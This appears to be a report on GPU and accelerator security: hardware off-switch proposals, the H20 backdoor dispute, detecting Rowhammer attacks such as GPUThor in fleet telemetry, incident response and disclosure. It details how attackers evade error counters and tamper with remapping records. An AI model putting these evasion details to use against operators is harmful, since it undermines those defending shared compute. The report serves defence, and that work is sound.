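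Two other proposals try to make the assumption safer. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the accelerator and a second processor that enforces the rules inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. The enclosure would have to work for years in an opponent's hands, and heat and false erasure would still be problems. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids the enclosure by spreading thousands of independent license checks through the chip's circuits, so an attacker gains almost nothing by disabling one. But the checks share a design, so a single flaw that worked on all of them at once would undo the redundancy, and someone who stole the key that signs licenses could issue valid ones without tampering with the chip.

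### The H20 dispute

China objected to such features before any law required them. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by US experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

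NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argued that hackers could also use such a feature and that no secret backdoor is good, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

Supporters of licensing can answer that their mechanism needn't be secret or give anyone remote access. A chip that checks a signed file and otherwise accepts no commands gives hackers much less to exploit than a hidden control channel does. NVIDIA's argument still has force, because whoever controls the licenses could shut down a foreign hospital's or bank's computers by declining to renew them. A thief or a mistake could also cause such a shutdown.

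Neither side's claim about the H20 is easy to check. To prove its claim, the regulator would need to demonstrate only one working backdoor. NVIDIA can't prove that none exists, since outsiders can't compare a modern chip with its full design. It could publish more of its security firmware, as OpenTitan does, which would at least let Chinese customers look for a tracking function in the code.

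## Monitoring a running fleet for attacks

Operators can also look for attacks in readings from running GPUs, such as error counts, temperature and power use. Most already collect this data to find failing hardware. In August 2026, when the GPUThor attack became public, NVIDIA advised customers to monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, according to OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing among research institutions. But worn memory, loose connectors and buggy programs cause the same readings far more often than attacks do.

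### What operators can read

| Signal | Attack it might show | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected memory errors | Rowhammer | Weak memory cells |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | Rowhammer that flips two bits in one block | Failing memory, background radiation |
| Row remapping | Repeated Rowhammer | Worn memory rows |
| Unexpected resets | Rowhammer used to crash the GPU; failed voltage glitches | Firmware bugs, power problems |
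| Driver error codes | Corrupted page tables; an interposer on the PCIe link | Program bugs, a loose card |
| Performance counters (counts of cache misses and similar events) | A spy program timing a shared cache | A program that uses memory irregularly |
| Temperature | A removed heat sink | A failed fan, a heavy workload |
| Power use | Unsafe voltage settings; an unauthorized program | A change in workload |
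| Failed attestation | Altered firmware | Repaired memory with an old driver |

Row remapping replaces a failing row of memory with a spare one. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, every memory bank has spare rows, and a swap is permanent and takes effect at the next reset. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* lists three events that set a failure flag: an error in a bank that already has eight remapped rows, a new error in a row that the GPU has already remapped, or an error after 512 total remappings. If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the fault, the card qualifies for replacement. Blackwell GPUs try to switch to a spare memory channel at the third remapping in one bank, so they may set the flag later or not at all.

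Errors in the small memories inside the processor are less alarming. NVIDIA (2023) expects background radiation to cause a few uncorrectable errors there in healthy hardware, and no longer replaces a GPU because of a single one.

The driver records many other problems under numbered codes called Xids. Code 79, for example, means the computer has lost contact with the GPU. A badly fitted interposer could cause this, but so could a badly fitted card. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* warns that a code often doesn't identify the cause, because corrupted memory could in theory produce almost any error. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* therefore tells customers to keep the complete message, with timestamps and any accompanying codes, and provides rules for interpreting combinations of codes.

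Maintenance guides usually treat warning signs as faults rather than attacks. Meta's *row_remap*, an automatic check for GPU fleets, treats row remapping as a memory defect that requires a reset or a new GPU. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* treats a temperature warning combined with a slowed clock as probable overheating. Both interpretations are reasonable because faults are so common, but as a result, a repair technician will probably be the first person to see signs of an attack.

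Most of these readings reach the operator through the driver, so an attacker who has taken over the host could falsify them. NVIDIA also provides the remapping counts and flags through a separate management connection that doesn't depend on the host's software. If the two sets of readings differ, the operator has a good reason to suspect the host.

### GPUThor on a card with ECC

The best test case for this kind of monitoring is the RTX A6000 that Lin and colleagues attacked with ECC on. Hammering caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and the card set its row-remapping failure flag within 18 hours, after the ninth error in one bank. An operator who checked the flag daily would have noticed the attack, but probably mistaken it for a worn-out card. The researchers add that owners could hammer their own cards to get free replacements, so the flag can also indicate warranty fraud.

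Lin and colleagues write that an attacker might still escape notice, partly because silent data corruption doesn't trigger row remapping. When three bits flip in one block, the GPU records a corrected error, and it remaps rows only after uncorrectable errors.

The corrected-error counter also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. With ECC off, GPUThor found about 1,500 flips per hour on this card. If the rate is similar with ECC on, the counter could stop within a few hours. An operator who compares daily totals might then see a high but stable number, which looks like an old problem that has gone away. Readings taken every minute would show the sudden rise.

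A patient attacker can also avoid the uncorrectable errors. Lin and colleagues found a way to locate dangerous combinations of bits by flipping the bits one at a time, which took about four days on the A6000. During that time the card would report only corrected errors, so the operator would depend on the corrected-error counter, which is the one that stops working.

Attackers can use the counter too, because any user can read it and see whether hammering flipped a bit that ECC then repaired. Hiding the counter from tenants wouldn't solve this, because they could still time a short GPU program, which takes 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrects an error while it runs.

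Someone with administrator rights can tamper with a card's record of remapped memory rows. Researchers have done this by rewriting the card's stored data between runs so that the card wouldn't retire the rows they were testing. Operators can guard against such tampering by regularly copying the remapping counts to another machine, since a drop in a count is suspicious.

The researchers left a detailed study of monitoring to future work. Their experiment shows what a hammered card reports, but not how many healthy cards an alarm based on those reports would flag.

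### How often healthy fleets fail

In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui and colleagues analyzed errors that occurred during 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a research supercomputer with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. Delta's H100s are built into GH200 modules and have 96 GB of HBM3, while its A100s have 40 GB of an older kind of HBM.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
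| GPU-hours per uncorrectable memory error | 283,271 | 88,768 |
| Row-remapping failures | 0 | 8 |
| Errors in the GPU System Processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| NVLink errors | 1,922 | 0 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

A single H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years. GPUThor's rate of one per hour is nearly 90,000 times higher. The comparison is rough because the A6000 uses GDDR6 and Delta's GPUs use HBM, but a healthy card of any type is unlikely to come close to GPUThor's rate.

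At Delta's error rates, a fleet of 10,000 H100s would have about 82 uncorrectable memory errors a month, and 10,000 A100s about 26. An alarm for every error would therefore be useless for finding attacks. It makes more sense to look for several errors on one card within a day.

Failing cards also produce clustered errors. Cui and colleagues report that technicians replaced two H100s because of uncorrectable errors and remapping failures. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would have about seven such failures a month, any of which might look like a Rowhammer attack. This estimate is based on only two cards, both fairly new. The cause of the remapping failures is also uncertain. Cui and colleagues attribute them to a lack of spare rows, but NVIDIA describes the error code they counted as a failure to record a remapping.

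One bad GPU can distort the statistics for a whole fleet. An earlier analysis in *Story of Two GPUs*, which included Delta's testing period, counted 38,905 uncontained memory errors, 99% of them from a single GPU. One error lasted 17 days and produced more than a million duplicate log entries. The later analysis covers only normal operation and counts 11 uncontained errors on the A100s. Both analyses merge identical messages that arrive within five seconds of each other, and an alarm system needs to do the same.

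New machines need their own error thresholds. During testing, Delta had a serious GPU error every 0.15 hours across the whole system, compared with every 1.4 hours for the A100s in normal operation. A card altered before delivery would arrive during this period, when its errors would stand out least.

Delta's logs can't show how often healthy GPUs correct single-bit errors, because the system didn't log them individually. Counts from other monitoring of A100 supercomputers differ about twentyfold between sites, so an operator would have to measure each fleet's normal rate.

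A wrong result doesn't show that anyone attacked the machine, because ordinary hardware faults can also corrupt data silently. While training a model on 16,000 GPUs, Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.8 hours and attributed about 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption in a GPU, or roughly one case every eight days.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For illustration, suppose an operator tests each of its 10,000 GPUs once a month, and an attacker targets one of them each month. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean GPUs would average about 50 false alarms a month and 0.9 true ones.

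In an average month, the detector raises 0.9 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.005, or about 50, false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

Staff would have to investigate more than 50 unaffected GPUs for each attack they found. The detector catches 90% of attacks, and catching all of them would raise the share of flagged GPUs that had really been attacked only to about 2%. The false-alarm rate and the number of GPUs tested affect that share much more.

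| Detector | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Same test every day, for an attack that lasts one day | 1,500 | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| Only the 500 GPUs that strangers can use, if all attacks happen there | 2.5 | 0.9 | 26% |
| All GPUs, with a second independent test that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 62% |

Narrowing the search is probably the easiest improvement. For Rowhammer, OSG recommends prioritizing shared systems, systems with GDDR6 cards, and systems where users can run any program.

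A second test helps as much as the table suggests only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. But a worn Hopper memory channel that NVIDIA has turned off can cause both memory errors and failed attestations.

Job records are a better second source. Cui and colleagues matched the times of GPU errors with the scheduler's records to find which jobs the errors had stopped. A security team could use the same records to see who was running programs before each error. Errors from a memory defect stay with the card after the tenant leaves, while errors from a Rowhammer attack recur when the attacker moves to another vulnerable card. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because some honest programs strain the hardware. Delta's engineers found that demanding machine-learning benchmarks often preceded errors in the A100's system processor.

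It is hard to prove that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 clean GPUs. By the same 3/p rule used for sampling a shipment, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 tests of clean GPUs without a false alarm. A 10,000-GPU fleet that tests each GPU once a month would need more than three months to run them. A laboratory with a few cards can show that a detector catches an attack, but it can't measure a false-alarm rate this low.

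### Timing attacks and attackers who adapt

A timing attack causes no memory errors, so a detector has to look for contention between the spy and the victim. Performance counters may show that a program repeatedly reads the same cache sets and misses. For CPU caches, researchers have proposed classifiers that learn this pattern from known attack programs. A classifier that scores well on those programs may still miss a spy that measures less often or mixes its measurements with ordinary work.

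The victim's response time may also reveal an attack. Even a simple alarm would catch PolicySniff, which slows the victim threefold, but Chen and colleagues' attack slows it by under 8%, which would be detectable only over several requests.

Suppose normal response times vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and the operator raises an alarm when the average of n requests is four standard deviations too high. The average varies by 5%/√n, so an 8% slowdown triggers the alarm after about six requests. If the spy measures only a quarter of the time and the slowdown falls to 2%, the alarm needs 100 requests, which a busy service reaches quickly. However, an innocent neighbor with a heavy workload also slows every request for hours, and averaging doesn't remove that effect.

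How slowly a spy can take measurements depends on the goal. A spy who wants to identify the model a company runs can spread the measurements over a week. But reading the tokens of a particular reply requires measuring while the model produces it, so skipping most of the measurements means missing most of the tokens.

Rowhammer attackers have much less freedom to adapt. On the A6000, they must activate a row at least 12,300 times before the next refresh of its neighbors, which comes within 32 milliseconds. Spreading the same activations over a minute would flip no bits. Counting each row's activations would therefore detect hammering more reliably than counting cache misses detects spying, but it requires counters in the memory system. Operators who see only total memory traffic can't easily distinguish hammering from an ordinary program that reads a lot of data.

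### Attacks that leave no signal

A magnetic probe, antenna or interposer that only picks up signals does not change the GPU's readings, so a shutdown during installation may be the operator's only chance to notice it. Reading data that another program left in GPU memory also looks like normal use, because it uses ordinary read commands.

Some active attacks are too brief for the usual monitoring to detect. Delta's GPU monitoring system takes one reading per minute, while a voltage glitch can be over in microseconds. If the glitch changes one answer without crashing the chip, only a check on the arithmetic is likely to catch it. A hardware Trojan that is waiting for its trigger produces normal results and may use too little power to measure.

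An attacker with a stolen attestation key can use it on another machine, so the GPU or CPU it came from may show no sign of the theft.

Fleet monitoring also doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest operator, because the operator collects the readings and can delete or withhold them. The customer can still request an attestation report, but it doesn't include a history of errors, temperatures or resets.

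## Response after suspected tampering

When monitoring raises an alarm, an operator usually has to act before knowing whether there was an attack. Suppose a cloud company rents one H100 to several customers, each for a few hours at a time. Over two days the GPU reports five uncorrectable memory errors. The next customer then requests attestation, and one measurement doesn't match its expected value.

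NIST, the US standards agency, publishes general guidance for parts of the response. SP 800-61 covers incident response, SP 800-193 covers firmware on devices including GPUs, and SP 800-161 covers the supply chain, including suspect parts. None of them explains what to save from a GPU or when to trust it again, so the operator has to infer that.

| Step | Basis in NIST guidance | What the operator has to infer |
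|---|---|---|
| Isolate | SP 800-61: contain the incident | Whether to isolate the GPU or the whole server |
| Save evidence | SP 800-61: collect incident data and protect its integrity | Which GPU readings a reset erases |
| Replace keys | SP 800-61: end the attacker's access | Which keys the attacker could have reached |
| Check firmware | SP 800-193: restore an authentic copy | What to do about closed firmware and altered fuses |
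| Check weights | SP 800-61: verify backups and restored systems | How to find changes that existed only in GPU memory |
| Inform tenants | SP 800-61: notify those affected | How much to say while the cause is uncertain |
| Reuse, return or destroy | SP 800-161: inspect parts and control their disposal | How much evidence is enough |

### A failing card or an attack

Failing HBM could explain both the memory errors and the attestation failure without any tampering. Attestation can fail under an old driver if the memory has previously been repaired.

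Rowhammer is an unlikely explanation, because the GPUs that support attestation use HBM or GDDR7, and nobody has publicly shown an attack that flips bits in either on a GPU. The errors are also less frequent than those researchers caused by Rowhammer on an RTX A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes 11 uncorrectable errors in a day from one memory bank and an average of about 23 over all four banks. Altered firmware remains possible, since it would fail attestation and could cause errors by running the memory outside its limits.

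At the Delta supercomputer's failure rate, a fleet of 10,000 H100s would have about seven cards a month with clustered errors. If one in ten of those also failed attestation because of a repair, the operator would see 0.7 innocent cases a month. If a real attack caused the same two signs once every two years, it would add 0.04 cases a month, so about 6% of cases would be attacks. That is too low to justify destroying a $30,000 GPU, but high enough to justify cheap, reversible steps.

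### Isolate the server, but leave it on

The operator should stop sending jobs to the whole server and cut its network connections, except for one management link that the response team controls. Isolating only the GPU isn't enough, because an attacker may already control the host. GPUBreach takes under 20 seconds on an A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. With ECC on, GPUThor needs four days of preparation, after which Lin and colleagues could gain control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes. An operator who reads the alarm an hour later will be too late to protect the host.

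Turning the server off would stop an attacker sooner, but it would also erase evidence. The contents of GPU memory fade, the temporary session keys disappear, and some error counters return to zero. Even a reset makes the GPU replace any failing memory row with a spare, after which investigators can no longer test the original row in the normal way.

Badly degraded cards are an exception. Lin and colleagues found that once a bank on the A6000 has used all eight of its spare rows, later errors in that bank remain reproducible after resets and reboots. A card with its remapping-failure flag set may therefore be better evidence than one with only a few errors.

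Before a reset, the team should save the following to another machine, roughly in this order:

1. A new attestation report with a fresh nonce, including the certificates and raw measurements
2. Error counters, pending row remappings, and clock, power and temperature readings, from both the driver and the separate management connection
3. The running programs and virtual machines, and who owns them
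4. Complete system, scheduler and BMC logs
5. Door records, camera footage, and photographs of the seals, cables and card

The attestation report is particularly useful because the GPU signs it, so the operator can't alter it without the GPU's key. Customers should keep their own copy of the failed report in case a dishonest operator discards the original.

Copying the GPU's 80 GB of memory would take about two seconds at the full speed of the PCIe link. But the copy would contain customers' prompts and models, so the operator would need the customers' permission or legal authority. Confidential computing protects customers' data from the operator, so if it is on, it should block the copy and keep investigators from seeing that evidence.

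NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide recommends a reset and a driver reload as the first response to a failed attestation. Both are sensible tests once the team has saved the evidence. If the failure persists, the cause is probably in the fuses or stored firmware. If it disappears, the team still can't rule out an attack, because the reset may have removed an attacker's temporary change.

An ordinary memory test is also inconclusive. It often detects worn memory cells but misses cells that flip only under hammering, so both a healthy card and a hammered one can pass.

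### Replacing keys

The operator should isolate the suspect server before creating new keys, or the attacker may read those too. The operator should then replace every secret the server held in main memory, such as the keys for its network connections, the keys that decrypt stored models, and passwords for other machines. The replacements should come from a machine that had no contact with the suspect server.

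The operator also has to decide how far back to go when replacing keys. An attacker who controlled the measurement code could have faked the last successful attestation, so it may not be a safe cutoff. A cautious operator would replace every key used since the last evidence that the GPU was intact, counting only evidence that doesn't depend on the GPU itself. That may mean replacing every key used since installation.

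Anyone who has already decrypted a model's weights keeps them. Re-encrypting the company's own copy with new keys protects only later versions.

NVIDIA burns the GPU's identity key into the chip, so nobody can replace it. If the key may have leaked, customers have to stop accepting that GPU. NVIDIA can revoke the GPU's certificate. The cloud company and its customers can also add the GPU to their own blocklists, which they can do immediately and reverse if it was a false alarm.

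Revoking a firmware version affects every GPU that runs it, not only those that were attacked. Suppose 100,000 GPUs run a version with a serious flaw, and attackers have used the flaw on 20 of them. If NVIDIA revokes the version's reference values, all 100,000 GPUs fail attestation until their owners update them, and services that require attestation before releasing keys stop working. If NVIDIA waits, customers keep accepting GPUs that may be under an attacker's control. A reasonable compromise is for NVIDIA to announce a revocation date and for customers with valuable secrets to raise their own minimum version immediately. This doesn't work for a flaw in the chip's permanent startup code, because there is no safe version to move to, and revocation would retire working hardware.

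### Checking the host and the weights

The operator should rebuild the host's software from a trusted image instead of trying to clean it. Under SP 800-193, a component that the attacker can't alter should restore the firmware. If the server has no such component, technicians can read the firmware chips with an external device and compare the contents with the manufacturer's files. On the GPU, they can compare hashes but can't inspect most of the code, because NVIDIA doesn't publish it.

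Stored weights are easier to check. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes each, so a computer that hashes 2 GB per second can hash it in 70 seconds and compare the result with a hash recorded earlier. But this checks only the copy on disk, so it would miss a change like the altered matrix library in the GPUBreach study. The University of Toronto Mississauga reports that this sabotage barely affected response time and calls it "all but undetectable".

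A reset removes such a change but doesn't correct the wrong answers it already caused. If the service keeps its requests, the operator can rerun a sample on a clean GPU and compare the answers. A fall in accuracy from 80% to zero would show up within a few requests, but a backdoor that needs a rare trigger probably would not. For a training run, the safest choice is to return to the last version of the model saved before the first suspicious error. This discards all the training done since then, and the operator can't be certain that the first error in the log was the first harmful one.

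### Telling the tenants

The company should notify everyone who used the server during the suspect period, including customers whose jobs ran on its other GPUs. It should tell them the times, the two warning signs and which keys to replace, and admit that it doesn't know the cause. Waiting for certainty is risky because only the customers can replace their own keys, whereas a false alarm would lose them a few hours of work.

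The company shouldn't accuse the customer whose job was running when the errors occurred, because that customer may also be a victim. Saileshwar, one of the GPUBreach researchers, warns that a downloaded game or AI model could carry out the attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* adds software packages and AI agents to the list.

### Reuse, return or destruction

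| Finding | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| Documented memory repair; attestation passes with a new driver; no more errors | Reuse |
| Documented memory repair; errors continue with no customers on the GPU | Return under warranty, after saving the evidence |
| Attestation still fails with a current driver | Keep out of service and ask NVIDIA to investigate |
| Signs of physical entry or deliberately altered fuses | Keep as evidence, then destroy |

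These decisions are inferences because NIST's guidance doesn't set a threshold for trusting a GPU again. In the example, the company should update the driver and look for a record of a memory repair. If it finds none, it should treat the mismatch as unexplained, even if the GPU works normally.

Returning a suspect GPU can end the investigation, because NVIDIA may repair or scrap it and the customer can't examine it afterwards. The failure flag that qualifies a card for replacement doesn't distinguish wear from hammering, so a warranty claim can succeed without anyone asking about an attack. SP 800-161 recommends agreeing in advance with suppliers on how to share information about incidents. A large buyer's agreement could require NVIDIA to hold a suspect GPU and report what it finds.

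Reinstalling the firmware doesn't necessarily make a GPU safe, because some changes are permanent. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes an example from November 2026. The CMP 170HX is a 2021 cryptocurrency mining card that uses the same processor die as the A100, with much of its memory and computing power disabled. A researcher called Kate disturbed the chip's voltage during startup and wrote fuses that NVIDIA had locked. This increased the card's usable memory from 8 GB to 80 GB and its compute units from 70 to at least 120. She reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, designed her glitching board.

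This is stronger evidence about data-center accelerators than the earlier glitch attacks on the Tegra and Epyc chips, although it comes from one researcher's blog. It means that a buyer of used cards can't assume the fuses are as NVIDIA left them, but it doesn't show that anyone can steal an A100's keys or defeat attestation on an H100.

### How NVIDIA handled GPU Rowhammer

An operator who suspects a hardware flaw depends on the manufacturer for information. That information can be slow to arrive, as it was when NVIDIA responded to the GPU Rowhammer studies.

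| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | NVIDIA's notice on GPUHammer recommends turning on ECC |
| November 2025 | Researchers report GPUBreach to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| April 29, 2026 | Researchers report GPUThor to NVIDIA, and also inform the three cloud companies |
| August 21, 2026 | NVIDIA publishes a new notice |
| August 25, 2026 | NVIDIA's requested embargo ends and the GPUThor paper appears |
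| November 15, 2026 | Planned release of the GPUThor attack code |

The 2025 advice was correct for the attacks known then, since ECC stopped GPUHammer. It reached universities quickly, for example through IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a message to an academic mailing list. But it was not always simple to follow. Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC turn it on automatically, while owners of older cards have to check a setting through the host or the BMC. This might require an account on NVIDIA's partner website, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Cloud customers typically have no access to the BMC, and the provider that rented three GPUThor test cards to the researchers didn't let them turn on ECC.

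Google paid Lin and colleagues a $600 reward for GPUBreach, but has paid $43,000 for some bugs in its Chrome browser. This suggests that Google considered the danger small, possibly because the researchers demonstrated the full attack on a workstation card, while cloud companies mostly rent out data-center GPUs. As of June 2026, seven months after receiving the report, NVIDIA had said only that it might update its guidance.

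The researchers confirmed the driver bugs behind GPUBreach on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. NVIDIA can fix the bugs with updates, but an update can't repair the memory on existing cards. NVIDIA had 118 days between the researchers' report and the end of the embargo, which was enough time to write advice but not to repair the flaw.

NVIDIA's August notice has no CVE number, which would identify the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) confirms that GPUThor had neither a CVE number nor a patch in early September. Many companies use software that searches their machines for problems with CVE numbers, and it won't find a vulnerable A6000 unless somebody adds it by hand.

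News coverage also made it harder to judge which cards needed attention. The Next Web reports that GPUThor takes over the host with ECC enabled on all four vulnerable models, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000.

The researchers gave operators 82 days between publishing the paper and the planned release of the code. By early December, no one appears to have reported a confirmed release or an attack that uses the code.

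### NVIDIA's advice and OSG's

NVIDIA now recommends both ECC and the IOMMU, along with monitoring and a review of who shares each GPU. This clearly improves on the 2025 advice, which relied on ECC alone. NVIDIA also suggests data-center products for customers who need more assurance. According to CyberInsider (2026), it cites tests that found no bit flips on GDDR6X and HBM2e.

OSG passed on these recommendations to its research sites and turned some of them into tasks.

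| Topic | NVIDIA's advice | OSG's instructions to its sites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable cards | Notes that the risk depends on the memory, platform and settings | List every GPU model and its memory type |
| Priorities | Review GPU sharing and isolation | Start with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and systems that run users' own programs |
| ECC | Turn it on where supported | Verify that it is on |
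| IOMMU | Turn it on and verify it | Verify that it actively restricts the GPU's memory access |
| Hardware choice | Use data-center products for higher assurance | No separate instruction |

OSG also told its sites that its shared pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6 but which NVIDIA had not confirmed as vulnerable. Sites can act on a list of specific models more easily than on a general warning.

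According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. This is true of the attacks that use double bit flips, but the one triple flip on the A6000 let the researchers take over the host with the IOMMU on.

The GPUThor researchers advise against putting different tenants on the same GPU, The Hacker News reports, while NVIDIA asks operators only to review the arrangement. For cards with known bit flips, the researchers' advice is better but more expensive to follow, because a provider that rents each GPU to several customers would have to replace those cards or leave part of each one idle.

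Both sets of advice focus on prevention and monitoring. OSG's instructions don't include a procedure for a site that finds a suspicious rise in errors. A sensible addition would be a step for saving the counters and job records before a technician resets the card.

### Who has to report tampering

No law appears to require companies to disclose accelerator tampering as such. Several general rules can apply, depending on its effects.

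| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours, to the regulator |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | A significant incident at a covered company, including many cloud and data-center providers | 24 hours for a first warning |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 11, 2026 | A manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | 24 hours for a first warning |
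| US securities rules | A listed company decides that an incident is material to investors | Four business days |

The five memory errors and one failed attestation probably wouldn't trigger any of these rules by themselves. If the team later found that someone had copied patient records, the GDPR deadline would start. If the attacker had copied only a model's weights, the company might only have to tell customers whose contracts require it.

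The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering a flaw like GPUThor, but its 24-hour reporting duty applies only to flaws used in real attacks, not to those shown only in a laboratory. California's 2025 law on frontier AI treats stolen or altered weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

As originally introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to tell the US government if they have credible information that someone has tampered with a controlled chip. Even if Congress passed that version, the reports would serve export controls, and cloud customers might never hear about them.

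### Real attacks

No real-world attack on an AI accelerator's hardware appears to have been publicly documented. Before GPUThor, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer outside research. In the known cases of altered hardware, such as the rebuilt RTX 4090s and the unlocked mining card, people wanted more performance from their own cards.

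The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because companies usually respond to memory errors by resetting the card and sending it back for a replacement. A company that did this after an attack would lose most of the evidence and have nothing to report.
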